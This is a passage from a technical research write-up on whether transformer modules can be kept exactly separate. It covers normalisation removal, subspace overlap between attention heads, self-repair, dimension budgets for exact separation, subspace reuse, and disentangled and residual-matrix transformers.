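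Another option is to replace normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, such as the tanh(αx) used in Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025. Kanavalau and colleagues describe Dynamic Tanh's performance as competitive in several settings. A function that acts on each coordinate separately can't carry anything from one block of coordinates to another, so structural zeros remain sufficient for separation. Dynamic Tanh would break a separation that relies on terms cancelling, because tanh doesn't preserve sums.

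### Removing normalisation after training

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed every LayerNorm from GPT-2 small by training it further on 500 million tokens. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced σ with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Removing all the LayerNorms at once ruins the model, so they removed one at a time and trained the model for a while after each removal. With σ fixed, LayerNorm is linear apart from a constant, so we can absorb it into the reading matrices and use the virtual-weight test again.

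Kanavalau and colleagues instead gradually remove all the chosen normalisation steps at the same time. The table gives the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. All the models had further training on it, including those that kept LayerNorm.

| GPT-2 model | LayerNorm kept | All removed, one by one | All but the last faded out | All faded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
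| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing LayerNorm usually increases the loss only slightly, but the increase can be much larger on rare inputs. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, Baroni and colleagues' version of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. A very small number of sequences cause this difference, and the median losses are nearly the same. The models without LayerNorm are also overconfident, and longer training didn't close the gap in loss. Kanavalau and colleagues' version without any normalisation has an average loss of 2.65 on the Pile, so the extreme failures are not inevitable.

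Kanavalau and colleagues also gradually removed normalisation while training models of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on simple stories. Removing all but the final normalisation step raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%. They caution that this result may not carry over to models with billions of parameters or to the extreme values found in them.

The final normalisation step is harder to remove because, without it, a model can lower its training loss by making its scores larger. Kanavalau and colleagues counter this with a penalty that pulls the length of the final stream towards a fixed target. For some proofs we could keep the final step. If it is an RMSNorm and the unembedding has no bias, a module with no path to the unembedding can only multiply all the scores at a position by the same positive number, which changes the model's confidence but not which token scores highest.

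### Bounding the scale factor

If we keep ordinary RMSNorm, we can still limit the leak. Let a be the part of the stream that the forbidden module can't change, and suppose the rest is orthogonal to a and has length at most B. Compared with a stream in which the rest is zero, normalisation then shrinks module j's readings by a factor between 1 and

√(1 + B²/‖a‖²)

With ‖a‖ = 5 and B = 12, the largest factor is 2.6, as in the example. With B = 1 it is about 1.02, so the first reading must lie between 1.18 and 1.2. A proof about j must then cover every factor in the interval. This adds one unknown number per position and normalisation step, however many dimensions the forbidden blocks have.

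To find B, we can start from the result in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) that the output of RMSNorm always lies on an ellipsoid determined by γ. The output's length is therefore at most √d times the largest absolute entry of γ. An attention head multiplies a weighted average of such vectors by fixed matrices, which limits how much it can write. Adding up the limits for the embedding and all the relevant modules gives B. This sum assumes that they all write as much as possible in the same direction, so the interval may be too wide to be useful in a large model.

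The length of the stream also varies widely in practice. Baroni and colleagues found that at the first token in GPT-2 medium, it grows from about 500 to 3,600 in one layer. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. The penalties used in the removal experiments make the lengths more uniform on training text, but they don't bound them for every input.

*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) uses a comparable bound for a different purpose. It bounds how far the RMSNorm factors at different positions deviate from their mean, and uses this to bound how much normalisation can change the similarity between tokens.

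We could also narrow the interval by adding a fifth coordinate to the example that always holds 100 and that no module may change. ‖a‖ is then about 100.1, and even B = 12 changes the readings by only 0.7%. The readings become about 18 times smaller, so the reading weights have to grow to compensate. We can't infer from this calculation how well a model with such a coordinate would train.

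## Do trained transformers already keep their modules apart?

If a model has no normalisation, or normalises each block separately, its weights alone determine whether one module can influence another. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly optimise for virtual weights of zero, but it might still nearly separate the modules. To judge whether it does, we have to distinguish separate modules from separate features. Features are separate if the model stores each piece of information, such as the previous token or the subject of the sentence, in its own subspace, whereas modules are separate if the virtual weights that the flow policy forbids are zero.

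A model can have separate features without separate modules. Suppose a two-dimensional stream stores one feature in each coordinate, and the correct values for some text are 5 and 1. Each head could handle one feature, with head A adding (5, 0) and head B adding (0, 1). But A could instead write along (1, 1) and B along (1, −1), so that both heads write to both features. If A adds (3, 3) and B adds (2, −2), the stream is again (5, 1), and later modules compute the same results. Removing A now leaves (2, −2), which is wrong in both coordinates, whereas in the first case it leaves (0, 1), with the second feature intact.

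Studies of trained models give fairly good evidence that features are largely separate. For modules, most of the evidence points the other way.

### What later modules read

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* found that the later heads' query matrices together read the entire stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The number of dimensions explains why. Each layer has 12 heads with 64 rows in each query matrix, for a total of 768 rows, and the stream has 768 dimensions. If the rows are linearly independent, a single layer is enough to read everything. The study tested only GPT-2 small, but the same count applies to any transformer whose head sizes in each layer add up to the width, as in the standard design, so we should expect the same result for most newer models.

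A single head still reads only a small part of the stream, so a feature can lie mainly in the subspace read by the heads that use it. The same study examined how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 do most of the copying, and their query matrices together read a 192-dimensional subspace. The direction that encodes the order of the two names had 91% of its length in that subspace, compared with about half for a random direction.

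The researchers then copied the stream's value along this direction from one sentence into another with the names in reverse order. The difference in score between the two names fell by 141%, so the model now scored the wrong name higher. When they used only the part of the direction that the three heads can read, the difference still fell by 128%. The feature therefore has a well-defined location in the stream, but other heads could read it too. The researchers suspect that the direction works so well partly because it also affects other heads in the later layers.

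### How far the subspaces of heads overlap

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared the write subspace of every head in GPT-2 small with the query, key and value subspaces of every later head. Their measure is

PK = cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θ₆₄

where θ₁ is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each further angle is the smallest that remains among directions at right angles to those already used. A shared dimension has an angle of 0 and adds 1 to the sum, so PK runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 64 for identical ones. It is 0 exactly when the virtual weight is zero.

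Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an average PK of 64²/768, or about 5.3, for random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream. Their variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a score of 0, which would mean exact separation, is almost 50 standard deviations below the average. Random weights are therefore far from exact separation, and training would have to create it.

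Training changes the overlaps. Scores between what heads write and what later heads read differ clearly from the random distribution. Pairings that can't carry a signal, such as one head's value subspace and a later head's write subspace, score much closer to it. The highest scores also tend to connect heads that earlier research found to work together, such as heads that copy the previous token and the keys of induction heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads by overlap and checked how well the top of the ranking picked out 36 heads with known roles in the name task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, PK scored 0.395 on average and the older measure by Elhage and colleagues scored 0.265. PK also did better in two newer models, BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190). All three models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the comparison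 leaves out feed-forward layers and normalisation.

Forbidding a connection can be unsafe even when its overlap is low. In the name task, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and other heads use this to steer attention away from that name. Yet the overlap between what the detecting heads write and what the steering heads' keys read is small. A flow policy that kept only the largest overlaps would cut this connection.

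Yamagiwa and colleagues also found a head in layer 4 that acts as a hub. It ranked highest of all the heads both for how much its value matrix reads where earlier heads write and for how much it writes where the keys of later heads read. It attends mostly to its own position, so it reads what is already in the stream there and adds a transformed version. They leave open how much this contributes, since the stream would carry the information onward anyway. But a hub like this undermines separation, because even if we set the direct virtual weight between two other heads to zero, the graph of possible influences would probably still contain a path through the hub.

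### Low-rank channels between heads

Two heads can communicate through far fewer than 64 dimensions. The product of a head's writing and value matrices is a 768 × 768 matrix in GPT-2 small, but its rank is at most 64. Singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into at most 64 pieces, ordered by strength, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used this decomposition to predict, from the weights alone, known interactions between heads in different layers. They also found that when a text contains many items that such a narrow channel has to keep apart, the items crowd the available space and the model has trouble copying the right one.

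A channel can carry more than one feature. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) analyzes the pairs of vectors that a head must match to determine where it attends. If the vectors on each side are orthogonal, the best solution gives each pair its own piece of the decomposition. If they are only nearly orthogonal, which the paper describes as more likely, each pair can use a combination of a few pieces. A head of rank r could then respond to more than r features, but we could no longer assign each piece to one feature. Yamagiwa and colleagues also cite Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), who show that many heads have several functions. For example, one head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small lowers the score of a name and also behaves like an induction head.

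A narrow channel is evidence that two heads have a dedicated connection, but separation also requires that other modules not write to that channel. Suppose the channel uses a single direction. The write subspace of a randomly oriented head contains, on average, 64/768, or one twelfth, of that direction's squared length. Dozens of heads and all the feed-forward layers write to the stream, so a proof about the receiver would have to allow for a contribution from almost every one of them.

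### How many dimensions each kind of module uses

The write subspace includes every direction a module could write to, but a module may use some of them very little. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured what attention and feed-forward layers actually write on ordinary text. They collected 10 million output vectors of each kind and computed the effective rank, which is

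exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the k-th singular value of the collected vectors divided by the sum of all the singular values. A singular value shows how much the vectors vary along one direction. With four equal singular values the effective rank is 4. With values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 it is about 2.6, although the vectors still span four dimensions.

The table gives the results as percentages of the stream's width. The effective ranks are typical of GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, and the other rows are for a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

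| Measurement | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | about 60% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Dimensions needed to restore 99% of the lost performance | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

For the last row, Wang and colleagues first replaced the vectors with zero and then put back the strongest directions until the model had recovered 99% of the lost performance. For attention, about 1,600 of the 4,096 dimensions were enough. This makes it easier to separate an attention layer from other modules, because the layer barely uses the other 2,500 or so dimensions. Those dimensions aren't completely free, however, because weak directions still have nonzero singular values. Three subspaces of 1,600 dimensions can't be independent in a stream of 4,096, so if the other attention layers need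 about as many, the model's 32 attention layers must overlap heavily.

Within a layer, the low rank of the attention output suggests that the heads are not kept apart. Their write subspaces together have just enough dimensions to fill the stream if they are independent. Wang and colleagues trace much of the low rank to the layer's output matrix, which shrinks some directions, and suggest that the heads' subspaces overlap. The version at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, is more definite, and its abstract attributes the low rank to this overlap.

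Feed-forward layers are the larger obstacle, because they write to nearly the whole stream in practice, not just in principle.

### Erasure and self-repair

A module that erases an earlier result has to collide with it twice. Suppose module i writes along w, a vector of length 1. To remove whatever lies along w, a later module needs the reading row wᵀ and the writing column −w. It then changes the stream from x to

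x − w (w · x)

which has no component along w. The virtual weight between the two modules is w · w = 1, and their write subspaces coincide. The heads that remove an earlier head's output in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* must do something close to this. A designer could permit such "memory management" in the flow policy, but every contract for the earlier module would then have to say how long its result lasts.

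That result comes from a four-layer model. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) offers indirect evidence from Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the layer where the stream's effective rank was lowest, attention raised it by 5.4% on average and the feed-forward layer lowered it by 6.6%. The two changes had opposite signs for both models on all three datasets. Feed-forward layers may therefore cancel some of what attention adds. But the effective rank also falls when a module strengthens a few directions that were already strong, so these figures don't show that the feed-forward layer removed anything.

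Self-repair is also a form of interference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that large language models contain backup modules, which normally do little but become active when researchers remove another module. Deleting module i therefore changes another module's output, which violates Goguen and Meseguer's definition of non-interference. Researchers also can't conclude that modules are separate just because removing one barely changes the final output, since a backup module may have changed its own contribution to compensate.

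Normalisation accounts for only a minor part of this response. The 2026 experiments by Gong, Gupta and their colleagues separated the two and confirmed self-repair with better controls, although they used models from 2019. A proof of non-interference has to hold for any function that could replace the one module i now computes, including what it computes after retraining. A backup module that reacts to i's absence would make such a proof fail, even if backups rarely matter in practice because nobody removes a head while a model is in use.

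### Features in separate subspaces

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on artificial data generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each produce one of three symbols, and the other two each produce one of four. Each combination of five symbols is encoded as a single token, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus a start-of-sequence marker. The model receives only the token numbers, which don't reveal that five processes produced them.

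To predict the next token, the model has to estimate the state of each hidden process. Each estimate has three components that sum to a fixed value, so it varies in two dimensions. Tracking the five processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 120-dimensional stream. Training reduced the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the stream from about 100 to 11. A 120-dimensional stream can't hold 242 dimensions, but models with a 480-dimensional stream gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain the finding.

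The subspaces were nearly orthogonal, but not exactly. Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time, kept the others fixed, and counted the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation. The five counts added up to 14, but the data from all five together needed only 12. If the subspaces were orthogonal, the two numbers should match. During training, the overlap between processes fell sharply only in each one's two main dimensions, and the smaller components continued to overlap. This much separation is impressive in a model that nobody designed for it, but a structural proof needs exact zeros.

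The model also tracked the five processes separately when doing so made its predictions worse. Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones. The best estimates for the processes were then no longer independent, so tracking them separately lost information. With 20% random tokens, the model still used about as few dimensions as without them. With more noise, it first settled on about ten dimensions and only later used more to make better predictions. Training therefore seems to favor separate features at first. Real text has many more dependencies than these artificial sequences, and Shai and colleagues say only that it is plausible that large models behave the same way.

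Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such subspaces in models trained on real text. Their idea is that features that exclude each other can share one small subspace. For example, the features for all possible previous tokens can share one because only one token can be the previous token. In a toy model with two groups of 20 such features and a 12-dimensional space, training gave each group its own five-dimensional subspace, orthogonal to the other group's.

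To find the groups in a real model, Huang and Hahn proceed as follows:

1. They rotate the stream and divide the new coordinates into blocks.
2. For each stream vector, they find its nearest neighbour within each block, and they adjust the rotation to make these distances as small as possible. A block that mixes unrelated features has more combinations of values, so its vectors lie further apart.
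3. If two blocks still carry much of the same information, they merge them.

They tested the result on GPT-2 small, where earlier research had established which information certain heads pass on. In five tests, they replaced the contents of one block at a time with those from another text and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the effect was distributed among the blocks. The coefficient is 0 if every block has the same effect and close to 1 if a single block has all of it. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for random blocks and 0.56 for the best alternative method. They also report that in models with 2 billion parameters, facts from the prompt and facts learned in training pass through separate subspaces.

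In GPT-2, there is a rotation under which most of the effect falls in a few blocks, although a coefficient of 0.71 means that some of it falls elsewhere. The blocks are orthogonal because the method allows only rotations and reflections, so their orthogonality is not a finding about GPT-2.

Replacing the contents of a subspace can give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes a direction among the neurons of one feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small. Changing the neurons' values along that direction reduced the difference in score between the two names by 47%, although replacing all of the layer's neuron values slightly increased it. The matrix that writes the layer's output to the residual stream ignores three quarters of the dimensions of the neuron space. The direction had one component that differed between the sentences but was ignored by this matrix, and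 another that affected the output but normally hardly varied. The intervention therefore changed the output through a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use. The paper argues that this is less likely in the residual stream, where Huang and Hahn work.

### Heads that share a computation

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, also presented at ICML in 2026, tests whether separate features lead to separate heads. It studies transformers trained on sequences with several independent factors. The models keep their estimates of these factors in orthogonal subspaces, but their heads don't always divide up the same way. Some heads each update one factor, others combine to update a single factor, and some contribute to several at once. The pattern depends on the process that generates the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

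This happens because, as in the two-dimensional example, the prediction task determines only the total that the heads add to each subspace, and that total can be divided among the heads in many ways. A head can therefore look meaningless by itself even when the heads together carry out exactly the predicted computation.

Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion less directly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* divides a model's weight matrices into simpler components, ignoring the boundaries between heads. Most components of the query and key matrices had nonzero weights in every head of the layer, and none was confined to a single head. The paper treats this as only weak evidence that heads share computations, because a nonzero weight may have little effect.

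Models also use the same modules for different purposes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identified the modules that matter most for each of several tasks in models such as Gemma 2 2B. The modules that two tasks shared were overwhelmingly feed-forward layers, while heads were more often specific to one task, which makes heads the more promising candidates for separation. But some heads are needed for almost all inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) sorted its inputs into frequency bands and found a core that the bands share. This core included all the induction heads in Pythia-1b and seven of the eight in Pythia-410m.

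If a head serves several features, we can try to divide it. Let P₁ and P₂ be the projections onto two orthogonal feature subspaces that together span the stream. The head's output matrix W then equals P₁W + P₂W, so we can treat the head as two modules, each of which writes to only one subspace. The model's output doesn't change, and each module satisfies a frame condition for the other's subspace.

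The division doesn't separate what the modules read. In the example with diagonal directions, A computes half the sum of the two correct values, (5 + 1)/2 = 3, and B computes half their difference, (5 − 1)/2 = 2. After we divide A, the part that writes to the first coordinate still adds 3, which depends on both features. If the second value changes from 1 to 3, A contributes 4 and B contributes 1, so the changes cancel and the first coordinate is still 5. A structural check would still find a path from the second feature to the first, and even a semantic check would accept the model only if the changes cancelled exactly for every input.

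## How many dimensions would exact separation use up?

Ordinary training leaves most modules overlapping, so a designer who wants exact separation has to build it in with structural zeros. Each block of coordinates reserved for one module then reduces the width available to the others.

### The dimension budget

The strictest kind of separation gives every module i a reader that recovers its output o_i and receives nothing from any other module. This means R_i W_i = I, and R_i W_k = 0 for every other module k. The write subspaces must then be independent. To prove it, suppose that some set of outputs adds up to nothing:

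W₁ o₁ + W₂ o₂ + … + Wₙ oₙ = 0

Multiplying both sides by R_i removes every term except o_i, so o_i = 0. As this works for every i, the sum is zero only if no module writes anything. Independent subspaces of dimensions k₁, k₂ and so on together span k₁ + k₂ + … dimensions, and the stream has only d, so

k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ ≤ d

The embedding also writes to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the 12 heads of a single layer write to 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions, which is already the stream's full width. The table shows how many dimensions the whole model would need.

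| Writers | Number | Dimensions each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 64 | 9,216 |
| Feed-forward layers | 12 | 768 | 9,216 |
| Embedding | 1 | 768 | 768 |
| All | 157 | | 19,200 |

Exact separation would require 25 times the actual width of GPT-2 small. In a standard model of width d, the embedding writes d dimensions, and in each layer the heads together write d and the feed-forward layer writes another d, so a model with L layers needs 2L + 1 times its width. With 48 layers, that is 97 times. Separating individual neurons would require even more dimensions. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer, which would bring its total to 46,848 dimensions, or 61 times its width.

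Leaving normalisation aside, 19,200 dimensions are also enough. We can store each head's 64 numbers in their own block, and each feed-forward layer's 768 in theirs. Module j then reads head i's block with the weights R_j W_i, and reads the embedding and the feed-forward blocks with its old matrix R_j. It receives the same numbers as before, so the wide model behaves exactly like the original. The virtual weights are now ordinary weights, so a designer can enforce any flow policy by fixing some of them at zero before training.

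If the width had to stay at 768, each of the 156 modules could have four dimensions of its own, with 144 left for the embedding. Real modules use far more than four. Measurements by Wang, Ge and colleagues suggest that an attention layer needs about 39% of the width and a feed-forward layer about 95%. If these figures held for GPT-2 small, the total would still be about 17 times the width, with two thirds of it coming from the feed-forward layers.

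### Forbidding only some connections

A policy that protects only a few results reserves far fewer dimensions. To protect the output of one head in GPT-2 small, we can reserve 64 dimensions for it and let everything else share the remaining 704.

For more complicated policies, suppose that each module reads one number and writes one number. We stack the reading rows into a matrix R and the writing columns into a matrix W. The product R W then contains every virtual weight, and its rank is at most the width of the stream. Conversely, any matrix of rank r can be factored into an R and a W for a stream of width r. The smallest width is therefore the smallest rank of any matrix that has zeros where the policy forbids a connection and nonzero entries where it requires one. Deaett and Grace (2025) study this minimum rank as a problem in pure mathematics in *Matroid adjoints and the minimum rank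 of zero-nonzero matrix patterns*.

Exact separation can require very few dimensions. For example, a stream of width 2 is enough for 100 writers and 100 readers when the only writer that each reader i must not read is writer i. If writer k has the column (1, −k) and reader i has the row (i, 1), the virtual weight between them is i − k, which is zero exactly when i = k.

However, each reader then receives one fixed mixture of the other 99 outputs, and training can't adjust the 9,900 permitted weights separately. To allow any values for these weights, the stream must be as wide as the largest rank the pattern permits. Deaett and Grace note that this rank is the greatest number of permitted connections we can choose without using any reader or writer twice. Here we can pair reader 1 with writer 2, reader 2 with writer 3 and so on, so the stream needs 100 dimensions, and we can reduce that to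 2 only by restricting the weights.

The smallest rank has no simple formula. A lower bound is the triangle number, which is the largest k for which we can choose k readers and k writers and order them so that every diagonal entry is nonzero and every entry above the diagonal is zero. In the example, the triangle number is 2, which equals the smallest rank. Deaett and Grace examine patterns whose smallest rank exceeds this bound. Exact separation in a transformer may take fewer dimensions, because the virtual weight from a later module to an earlier one has no effect and can take any value.

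### Clearing a subspace and using it again

The budget so far reserves each module's block for the whole run, even if the last module that reads the block is in the next layer. Another module could reuse the block after that last read. But modules only add to the stream, so the new result would be mixed with the old one unless something removed the old one first.

An erasing module reads the value z of a coordinate and subtracts it, which one ReLU neuron can't do for both positive and negative values. Two can, because

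ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

The same equation holds for GELU, the smoother activation function that GPT-2 uses. Clearing 64 dimensions therefore takes 128 neurons, about 4% of a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small. An attention head is less suitable because softmax gives some weight to other positions, so the head would subtract a slightly wrong value.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses clearing in proofs about looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. Without clearing, a layer's output from one round would interfere with its work in the next. In one construction, eight layers help decide whether a text belongs to a regular language, a set of texts that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. The model repeats these layers about log₂ n times for n tokens, but its width doesn't depend on n. Merrill and Sabharwal choose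 the weights by hand and assume an idealised form of attention, so the construction shows that reuse is possible but doesn't show that training would find it.

Merrill and Sabharwal's models normalise whatever a layer reads, which makes clearing a block harder. If a block holds (3, 4) and the layer reads it scaled to length 1, as (0.6, 0.8), subtracting that copy leaves (2.4, 3.2) instead of (0, 0). They have two solutions. A layer can store its result with length 1 from the start, so that the copy is exact, or a later layer can repeat the original computation with the signs flipped, which cancels a result of any length. The second solution keeps the original inputs in the stream until that later layer, so their blocks stay occupied for longer.

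Clearing lets modules use the same dimensions at different times instead of separate ones, much as a program reuses a memory address after freeing it. In the first section's example, module A's contract required its output coordinate to start at 0, and a clearing module restores this condition for the next owner. The frame condition only has to protect a result from when a module writes it until its last reader has run. A reader that ran too late would read the new owner's values, an error programmers call "use after free".

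The width we need is then the largest number of dimensions in use at any one time. In the following example, step 0 is the embedding, and each later step writes one result. A clearing module for each result runs in the same step as the last module that reads it. Modules in the same step all read before any of them writes, so a new result can take over the space in that step. The unembedding reads results 4 and 5 at the end.

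| Step | Reads | Size of new result | Its coordinates | Dimensions in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 4 | 1–4 | 4 |
| 1 | result 0 | 2 | 5–6 | 6 |
| 2 | result 0 (last time) | 3 | 1–3 | 5 |
| 3 | result 1 (last time) | 4 | 4–7 | 7 |
| 4 | result 2 (last time) | 2 | 1–2 | 6 |
| 5 | result 3 (last time) | 3 | 3–5 | 5 |

Giving each of the six results its own block would take 18 dimensions, but 7 are enough if modules reuse dimensions whose results are no longer needed. The peak number of dimensions in use at once is always enough. When a module needs k new coordinates, those k plus the coordinates still in use never exceed the peak, so at least k coordinates must be free. The module can use them even if they aren't adjacent.

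Reusing a block makes the proof harder. The virtual weight between the block's first owner and a reader of its second owner is not zero, so the structural check finds a path between them even though the first result is gone. We also have to prove that the clearing module leaves exactly zero, which depends on terms cancelling and can run into rounding problems. An architecture could avoid this by setting the block to zero itself instead of using a module, and the check could then end the path there.

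The number of dimensions that reuse saves depends on how long results have to last. If GPT-2 small kept its embedding throughout, and every other result were last read two layers after the layer that wrote it, the peak would be 768 dimensions for the embedding plus 4 × 768 for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of two layers. The total is 3,840 dimensions, or 5 times the width instead of 25 times. In an ordinary transformer, any later module may read any earlier result, so nothing could be cleared before the end.

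### Appending outputs instead of adding them

A transformer can also keep outputs apart by appending each one to the stream, as Friedman and colleagues do in their Transformer Programs. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, define a simplified model of this kind, the disentangled transformer. It has only attention layers and no normalisation. For a vocabulary of S tokens and texts of T positions, it works as follows:

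1. Each position starts with S + T numbers, all of them zero except for a 1 that marks the token and a 1 that marks the position.
2. Each head compares positions with a single matrix, which replaces the query and key matrices. It then computes a weighted average of the complete stream vectors.
3. The model appends the averages from all the heads in the layer to the stream.
4. After the last layer, an output matrix reads the whole stream.

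No module changes an existing coordinate, so every frame condition holds. This doesn't guarantee non-interference, because a later head can read anything in the stream.

Nichani and colleagues prove that for every ordinary attention-only transformer, whatever its width, some disentangled transformer with the same depth and number of heads gives the same output on every input. Conversely, every disentangled transformer is equivalent to an ordinary one as wide as the disentangled transformer's final stream.

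For the first half, they construct a matrix Z for each layer that turns the disentangled stream h̃ into the ordinary stream h = Z h̃. Z starts as the token and position embeddings side by side. At each layer they extend it with one block VZ per head, where V is the matrix that the ordinary head applies to what it copies. If h = Z h̃ before a layer, the disentangled heads can reproduce the ordinary attention weights by including Z in their comparison matrices. Averaging over positions and multiplying by Z can be done in either order, so h = Z h̃ also holds after the layer. In the other direction, a sufficiently wide ordinary transformer can leave coordinates at zero until a head writes to them, because adding a head's output to an empty block is the same as appending it.

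The width follows the recursion

d₀ = S + T, and d_ℓ = (1 + m_ℓ) d_{ℓ−1}

where m_ℓ is the number of heads in layer ℓ. With one head per layer the width doubles each time. For example, the two-layer model in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) goes from 2D to 4D to 8D, where D is the size of one input item. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) has the same doubling.

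This growth is much faster than in the 25-fold budget, where each layer adds a fixed number of dimensions because each head stores the 64 numbers it computes. A disentangled head appends a copy of everything it reads, including the copies that earlier heads appended. In a model with two layers of one head each, the final stream has four parts: the input, the first head's copy of it, the second head's copy of the input, and the second head's copy of the first head's copy. The design therefore gives a block to every path through the heads instead of every head.

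Storing 64 numbers per head for the attention layers of GPT-2 small takes 768 + 9,216 = 9,984 dimensions, 13 times the model's width. The recursion multiplies the starting width by 13 at each of 12 layers, or by about 23 trillion in total. The theorem establishes what such models can compute, but a model of that size would be impractical to build.

Researchers use the design for small models because it makes the connections visible in the weights. Nichani and colleagues trained a two-layer version with 10 tokens and 20 positions, which gave widths of 30, 60 and 120. Each token in their texts depended on at most one earlier token. In the second layer's 60 × 60 comparison matrix, only one 10 × 10 block grew large. This block matches the current token against the tokens the first head copied, which is the connection an induction head needs. The other entries stayed small, but nothing forced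 them to be zero. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) adapts the same design to relative positions, the distances between tokens.

### Width, parameters, computation and memory

In an ordinary transformer, widening the stream enlarges every reading and writing matrix in proportion, because one side of each matrix is as long as the stream. Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, calculate that doubling the width of a model with GPT-2 medium's other dimensions adds 100% to its parameters and about 94% to its computation. The computation grows slightly less because comparing queries with keys depends on the size of the heads, not the width of the stream. Other architectures can widen the stream without this proportional growth.

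Structural zeros break this link, because if a module writes only to its own block, its writing matrix doesn't grow with the stream, and its reading matrix grows only with the blocks it may read. The table gives the number of weights in the heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, excluding biases and embeddings.

| Version | Width | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 768 | 85 million |
| Wide, no structural zeros | 19,200 | 2.1 billion |
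| Wide, own block for writing, all earlier blocks readable | 19,200 | 651 million |
| Wide, own block for writing, 768 dimensions readable per module | 19,200 | 78 million |

The last version has slightly fewer weights than the original because heads store their 64 numbers directly and need no writing matrix. The unembedding needs a restriction too, because reading all 19,200 dimensions with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would take another 965 million weights. A strict flow policy therefore keeps the number of parameters down but limits how many earlier results each module can use.

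Computation scales with the number of weights only if the software skips the zeros. If it stores the full matrices and multiplies by zero, the last version needs as much computation as the second.

Memory matters mainly in training, when the computer keeps intermediate values to calculate how to adjust the weights. For a text of 1,024 tokens, at two bytes per number, one copy of the 19,200-dimensional stream takes 39 megabytes, compared with 1.6 megabytes for the original. Storing a new copy after each of the 24 attention and feed-forward layers would take over 900 megabytes. But if every block has one owner and is never cleared, the final stream contains all the earlier ones, so one copy is enough. That copy holds as many numbers as 25 copies of the original stream, one for the embedding and one after each layer. Reusing blocks reduces the width, but clearing them destroys earlier values,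 so one copy is no longer enough.

Mak and Flanigan make width cheap in a different way. Their Residual Matrix Transformer replaces the stream vector with a matrix M. A head that computes the 64 numbers v adds w vᵀ to M, where w is a learned vector called a key. Another head reads with a key r and obtains

rᵀ M = (r · w₁) v₁ᵀ + (r · w₂) v₂ᵀ + …

Each virtual weight between heads is now a single number, r · w, which is zero when the two keys are orthogonal. Doubling the size of M only lengthens the keys, which adds less than 1% to both parameters and computation.

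The dimension budget still applies. Independent storage for GPT-2 small would need 300 keys: 144 for the heads, 144 for the feed-forward layers (12 per layer) and 12 for the embedding. Each key would have to be 300 numbers long, so M would have 300 × 64 = 19,200 entries, as before. But the keys of the heads and feed-forward layers together would contain only about 260,000 numbers.

Mak and Flanigan trained models the size of GPT-2 small with residual streams of 384 to 4,096 dimensions, and prediction error fell with every increase in width. The widest model needed 25% fewer tokens than the 768-dimensional one to reach the same error. A larger model, with a residual stream four times as wide as its ordinary counterpart's, took 7.17 seconds per training step instead of 4.06, although it did less arithmetic. Mak and Flanigan expect better software to reduce the difference.

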